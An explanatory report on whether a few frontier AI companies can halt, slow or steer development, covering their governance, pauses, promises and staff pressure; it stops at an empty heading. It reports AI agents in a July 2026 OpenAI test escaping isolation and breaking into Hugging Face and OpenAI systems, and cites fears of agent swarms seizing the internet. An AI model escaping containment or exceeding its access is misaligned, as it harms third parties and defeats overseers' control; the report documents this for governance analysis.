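# Private control over frontier AI development: whether a few companies can halt, slow or steer it, and the limits of voluntary self-governance

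## What would it mean for a few companies to halt, slow or steer AI development?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are only a handful of them, and a few executives make their largest decisions. In September 2026, one of those executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called on the industry to leave more time between advances, and the heads of two rival companies publicly agreed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Their wanting to slow down does not mean they can. To judge what these executives could do, it helps to know who they are, how a company builds a model, and where in that process someone can step in.

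### The companies and their leaders

Five American companies make up most of the list in December 2026. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sundar Pichai runs Google, and Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk founded and runs xAI. When President Donald Trump and the industry signed a voluntary safety accord on September 29, Brockman signed for OpenAI, and Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk signed for their companies, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Jensen Huang also signed, for Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry trains on. Chinese companies also build strong models. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer cannot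 recall them.

Few companies develop frontier AI, mostly because it takes a lot of expensive computing power. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. A net loss can include accounting charges as well as money spent, so this is not the price of a model. Still, a newcomer would need backers willing to keep funding it through losses like these. Anthropic found such backers, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that it went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

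Experienced staff are also scarce, and the same people move from one company to another. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI and became chief scientist of Meta AI.

### The dangers at issue

People who want to slow down worry first about loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them, who cannot stop them. A small version of this happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet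 with a network of hijacked computers. A separate danger is misuse, in which a model obeys a user who wants a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Both dangers could grow faster than anyone's ability to manage them if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

### From first experiment to release

Companies divide a model's life cycle in different ways. OpenAI's entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* listed pre-training, post-training, product development and policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Five stages are enough to identify where a company could stop or slow development.

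The first stage of development is research, in which staff run small experiments to find out which ideas to use in the next model. An executive can slow this stage by giving researchers fewer chips, or can end a line of work altogether, probably without outsiders noticing.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and takes the most computing power. During this stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Starting a run commits a great many chips to one project, so this is a natural point for a chief executive to say no. Stopping a run that has already begun is not technically hard. OpenAI now keeps its training environments off the internet and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

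In later training, developers make the raw model useful by adjusting it to human preferences and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Executives can intervene before or during a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. These guidelines would spread the power to stop a run well beyond the chief executive. OpenAI had begun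 to put them into practice and expected to revise them.

The company then uses the model internally to write code, analyse data and run experiments, usually before any customer sees it. Management can restrict which staff have access, which tools the model can use and how closely it is monitored. However, one company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment.

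Release is the last decision, and the one the public can see. A company can delay a product, restrict it to chosen customers, or add safeguards such as filters and monitoring. Safety frameworks, the companies' written policies on dangerous capabilities, have often placed their main restrictions on release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" capability before deploying it. It must have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans, only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical".

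### Why holding back a product may not slow the research

A company's staff can still use a model that it declines to release. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model on April 7, it polled 130 employees from its research teams about working with a preview version. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But even half that gain would be large, and it came before the model was made public.

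Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and revealed within days that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Withholding a product could even speed up research a little, since chips that are not serving customers can be used for experiments.

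A model can do harm without being released to customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had turned down their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a ban on new releases would not have prevented either breach.

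### Recursive self-improvement

All this matters more if the models inside a company are helping to build their successors. How far such "recursive self-improvement" has gone depends partly on how the term is defined. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not arrived and was not inevitable. In September Amodei used the term more loosely, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes "strong recursion", the runaway version, from a weak kind in which AI-assisted research moves faster than institutions can respond, and thinks even the weak kind might be reason enough to slow down.

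Anthropic has substantial evidence for the weak kind. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up roughly threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

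That test comes with a fixed goal, and choosing goals is the harder part of research. To test judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This trend is more interesting than the 64% itself. Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. Claude is also not an ideal judge of another Claude's suggestions.

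The main question is whether progress needs the judgment that humans still supply, and Anthropic argues that it mostly doesn't. It says that big new ideas are years apart, and that in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. On this view, a few humans choosing directions for many AI workers would already produce compounding gains. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, because more computing power and data may not produce good research judgment, or chips and electricity may run short first. If chips are the limit, large numbers of AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting to use the same machines.

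If Anthropic is right, however, decisions about research and internal use most affect the field's speed, and outsiders see very little of either.

### Halt, pause, pacing and steering

Public debate tends to blur several different actions, such as asking for the option to pause AI development and calling for a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work, in a passage that Scientific American quoted. The headline of a news story about the same text, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging a global pause.

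To **halt** is to stop developing more capable models with no set date for resuming. None of the five companies has done this. As an example of a halt imposed by government, Leicht suggests that politicians who panic before anyone has prepared a better plan might "just shut down a lab or two".

In a **pause**, a company stops training, internal use or release for a limited time or until it has met some condition. OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to stop its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) described a pause in training and evaluation of its most capable models. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the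 company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. A company can therefore stop work at one stage and continue at another, so the claim that OpenAI paused is not very informative unless it specifies what stopped.

**Pacing** means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. According to Leicht, companies could put fewer resources into development, clear safety standards before going further, or accept a cap on how much progress they make in a given time. Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move computing power from research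 to running finished models for customers is an example of the first. Leicht thinks such limits would be fairly easy to game, and complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. The distinction between pacing and pausing is also loose. OpenAI announced its summer measures under the title *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while Heath called them a pause.

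**Steering** is choosing what to build, for whom and with which safeguards. It need not change the speed of development. Anthropic steered when it held Mythos back from general release and, through Project Glasswing, used the preview version to look for security holes in the world's most important software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious ones, which defenders could start to patch. Executives make such choices routinely, and they don't need their rivals to agree.

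### Authority, effect and enforcement

When people argue about whether the companies "could just stop", they are often arguing about different things.

Sometimes people who ask whether a company can halt AI development mean whether its executive has the authority to order a stop and whether that order would stand. The answer depends on who owns the company and who sits on its board, so it differs from one company to the next.

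Sometimes people mean that a company's decision would change how the whole field develops. A chief executive could use complete authority over a company to pause its work and still leave the field moving about as fast as before, if close rivals kept going. Many insiders expect something like this. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and every country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The effect of a lone pause depends on how far behind the rivals are.

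Sometimes people mean enforcement, or whether anyone could make an executive keep a promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The September accord commits its signatories to internal controls and independent audits, but Mascellino reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

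## Who inside each company can order a stop, and who can overrule them?

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive could order a training run stopped, and the order would stand unless the board overruled it. None of the five largest frontier developers works quite like this. At Meta and at SpaceX, which bought xAI, the chief executive also controls most of the shareholder votes. At Google, two founders who no longer run the company hold about half the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body power over the board, hoping that it would put safety first even when doing so became expensive.

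### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It held about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, but it has special voting rights. According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Those directors can dismiss Altman.

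The Foundation is less independent than this sounds. When the restructuring took effect, its board and the company's board had almost the same members, including Altman.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to block a release of any body at the five companies. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Under the October 2025 agreements, the committee can order safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. But halting a release would not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model internally or training the next one.

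The agreements could also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the terms.

### Anthropic

Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders, as described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and vote a single special share. Another special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic warned that members of the public who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class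 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

Anthropic describes the trust as generally having the authority to elect a majority of the board, but that majority depends on one seat. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trustees elect three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and Ortutay expects the founders to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is to sit on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. So if the trustees wanted to replace the chief executive over a safety dispute, they could choose three directors who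 agreed with them, but they would still need a fourth vote.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with management would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

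The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees other than the founders receive a class of share that votes only on certain limited matters. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune. The trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so its exact terms are hard to check.

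Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust is a safety body and thinks it looks more like a good general governance body. The current trustees' careers support that view. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. One seat is empty. The trust should matter more over time, because the founders' special share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

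Decisions about particular models fall mainly under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust, which must both approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trustees would have a veto in that situation, which may be what Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) refers to when it reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Otherwise, the main check on the chief executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a company employee.

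### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Sundar Pichai runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholder votes, according to Alphabet's annual reports. Their shares carry ten votes each. The board can dismiss Pichai, and Page and Brin can replace the board if they vote together. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has less formal power than Pichai. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence, partly because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had turned them down. Internal councils made up of Google employees review DeepMind's most capable models.

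At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares. He casts about 60% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company, according to Meta's recent proxy statements. The board could formally dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board.

Elon Musk's hold on SpaceX is tighter still. He had 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to go public in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and Wang reported for Reuters that Musk would remain chief executive and chair a board of nine. Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended filing, Musk's Class B shares let him elect a majority of the directors, and he can elect the rest while he holds most of the combined vote. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), overseers of several funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only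 by voting against himself.

Musk and Zuckerberg could therefore order a halt with less risk of being overruled than Altman, Amodei or Pichai. The same votes would also let them ignore calls for a halt from anyone else inside their companies.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who chooses the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
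| OpenAI | No single shareholder | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | Executives; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% | The trust elects three directors and the founders can elect three; the seventh needs the support of both | The board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust in one situation |
| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, with just over half between them | Shareholders, so Page and Brin if they agree | The board | Executives and internal councils |
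| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg and his executives |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with 85.1% before the listing | Musk | Class B shareholders, in effect Musk | Musk and his executives |

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

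This allows directors to lose money for a good reason. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered factors besides the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could defend an expensive pause in court more easily than a conventional company's directors.

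Forcing directors to pause is harder. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public who fears harm from a model cannot. The shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was worth $10 billion. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million. A shareholder who sues must show more than a bad decision, because the statute protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved what they did.

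Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust. OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can also go to court to hold it to its purpose.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI dropped that status in Nevada in 2024, but this became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

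### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

The best-known test of this kind of control came at OpenAI in 2023, before most of these arrangements existed. A nonprofit board of six people controlled the company. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat, although it had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and the staff very little explanation.

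Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Talks failed, and late on Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft and that colleagues could join them.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though he had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal under which Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

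Nobody had challenged the legal power of OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman. The directors lost because the people who built the models were willing to leave and another company with plenty of money and chips was ready to hire them all. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. A board that orders a stop today could face the same problem if its staff disagreed and a rival was ready to hire them.

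The comparison has limits, though, because nobody was trying to stop a training run. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was not wholly absent from the dispute. Directors who could point to a specific danger, such as a model that had broken out of its test environment, might have kept far more of the staff on their side.

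The crisis also set a board against a popular chief executive. If Altman had ordered a pause, the loyalty that brought him back might have helped him carry it out. The crisis is therefore better evidence that a board would struggle to impose a stop than that an executive would.

Anthropic's new structure gives a similar alliance a formal role. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees can together overrule the trust, whose members are appointed to protect the mission, without having to threaten to leave.

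### The pull of money

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they have no direct way to force Anthropic to train or release a model. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would hurt employees who hold a lot of stock. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, which left most of their holdings exposed to the price.

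Anthropic's spending commitments are a more direct source of pressure. By the time it amended its filing in early November, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion. Commitments of that size make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Some of the money goes to a rival, SpaceX, which has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month.

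Anthropic could still afford a short pause. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. If it paused training but kept selling its existing models, it could use the idle chips to serve customers. The danger to its business would come later, if customers moved to rivals with better models.

In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their returns against its public purpose, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads it as promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, while making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.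 In his account, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan seems unlikely to be eager to slow down, although the plan is consistent with Amodei's position that everyone should slow down together.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars.

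By contrast, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, in an interview released on September 12, ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. This is some evidence that an executive can put off a very large financial gain. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change, since Altman ruled out only that year and OpenAI still has private investors who expect a return. Staying private also limits what outsiders can learn about the company. Gadinis expects listed companies to disclose much more about themselves, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors ask questions.

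### Staff as a check

OpenAI's employees used their power to restore a chief executive in 2023, and some employees of frontier AI companies used theirs to argue for more caution in 2026.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing the same month, though the resignation may not have prompted it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

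By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the argument more broadly in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

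When employees resign, the company loses scarce skills and the credibility that safety researchers lend it, and the employees are freer to speak. The strongest reason to stay is that outsiders see so little of what happens inside. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with most of its staff, lets them report breaches anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Someone who resigns loses that access, and the company may hire a replacement who worries less. Those who stay can also act together, as more than a thousand did in July when they signed the statement on pacing. The 2023 letter worked because nearly everyone threatened to leave at once. A few resignations spread over several months put much less pressure on management.

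*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way to organise that kind of threat to push for a pause. Each researcher would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier developer made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety. A website would verify each person's employer and publish a running count for each company, with the companies' names hidden. It would reveal the signatories only once enough people had signed at every company. The main attraction of the idea is that nobody would have to move first.

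The proposal has serious practical problems. Organisers would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal does not fully solve this. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on work visas such as the H-1B would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at Chinese companies, whom the proposal would ideally include, could face worse.

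A commenter on the proposal objected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that xAI and other developers were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would require their staff to join the walkout too. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. If AI systems take over more of the research, they will be able to continue much of the employees' work after a walkout.

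## What have the companies' leaders promised about risk?

The leaders of the frontier companies have said a great deal about risk, but most of their statements don't commit them to anything. An executive can warn of a danger, offer to slow down if rivals do, ask a government to step in, or promise to act whatever anyone else does. Headline writers tend to treat these as the same. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise today only if it is unconditional, and very few of the promises are.

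### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter for its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the final stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a possible trigger.

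When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept on its website the charter in which it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. The promise is a weak restraint because OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and it never has to act on the promise if it expects to build AGI first itself. Anthropic describes itself as much the sort of project the charter describes, and OpenAI has continued to compete with it. The charter gives rivals, employees and the public no way to make OpenAI comply.

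In November 2023, The Information reported that the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had turned them down. The directors urgently needed a new chief executive and don't seem to have been acting on OpenAI's charter.

### Warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Zuckerberg did not. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, Bill Gates, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI.

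Many people learned from the statement that the heads of three leading AI companies thought the technology they were building might kill everyone. But the statement required no action from them. A company can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority and still start training a larger model right away.

Two months earlier, Musk and thousands of others had signed a more demanding open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major developer paused, and Musk announced xAI that July.

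Amodei's warnings have become longer and more urgent. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-level damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "I believe we are entering a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Someone who thinks the technology is inevitable will see little point in stopping alone, however dangerous they believe it to be.

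### Offers to slow down if others do

A week before that essay appeared, Amodei and Hassabis both discussed slowing down at the World Economic Forum in Davos. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, he said he thought he would. Amodei, on a panel with Hassabis, said he would prefer a slower pace too, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology about as fast and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he suggested, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. He did not explain how they would get Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg to agree.

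In June, Anthropic offered in writing to pause if other frontier developers did so too. The offer appeared in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement from the company's in-house Anthropic Institute. Anthropic also argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace the acceleration of AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. So by the company's own account, nobody yet had an organised way to take up the offer.

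Offers like these are somewhat useful because once several leaders have said publicly that they would stop if the others did, any of them would find it awkward to refuse when somebody proposes terms. But the conditions make the offers easy to back out of. Hassabis was answering a question about every company and every country stopping, so one holdout anywhere would release him from his offer.

### Requests to governments

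Over about five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. A later column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series compared them. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before public release and the United States to set the terms. They disagreed about who should have the final say, and each took his regulatory model from an older industry.

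- Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a model's release from its first day. He set out his views in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.
- Hassabis wanted a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and the federal government oversees. Companies would submit models for review voluntarily at first, and passing could later become a condition of selling them. He thought the industry would probably have to pay for it, so that the body could afford good engineers and enough computing power.
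- Altman, in the Financial Times, proposed a forum along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would lead it, and it would certify countries as well as companies, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward for complying.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

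Asking for a regulator is easier for a company than restraining itself, because a regulator would also restrain its rivals. Regulation might even help the companies that ask for it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, and Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics call this regulatory capture. A chief executive could make the same request out of sincere fear or to shut out competitors, so the plans are poor evidence of either motive. They also focus on the point just before release, which leaves a company fairly free to train a model and use it internally.

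On July 28, employees made a different request in *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Those tools might include ways to verify that a slowdown is happening. The employees did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

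The statement's website has put the number of signatories at 1,171, while Nolan reported more than 1,200 the day after publication. Senior signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

The signatories agreed on little about what should come next, and not all of them can be counted as supporters of a slowdown. In comments from the website, collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do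 more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

### Amodei's September essay

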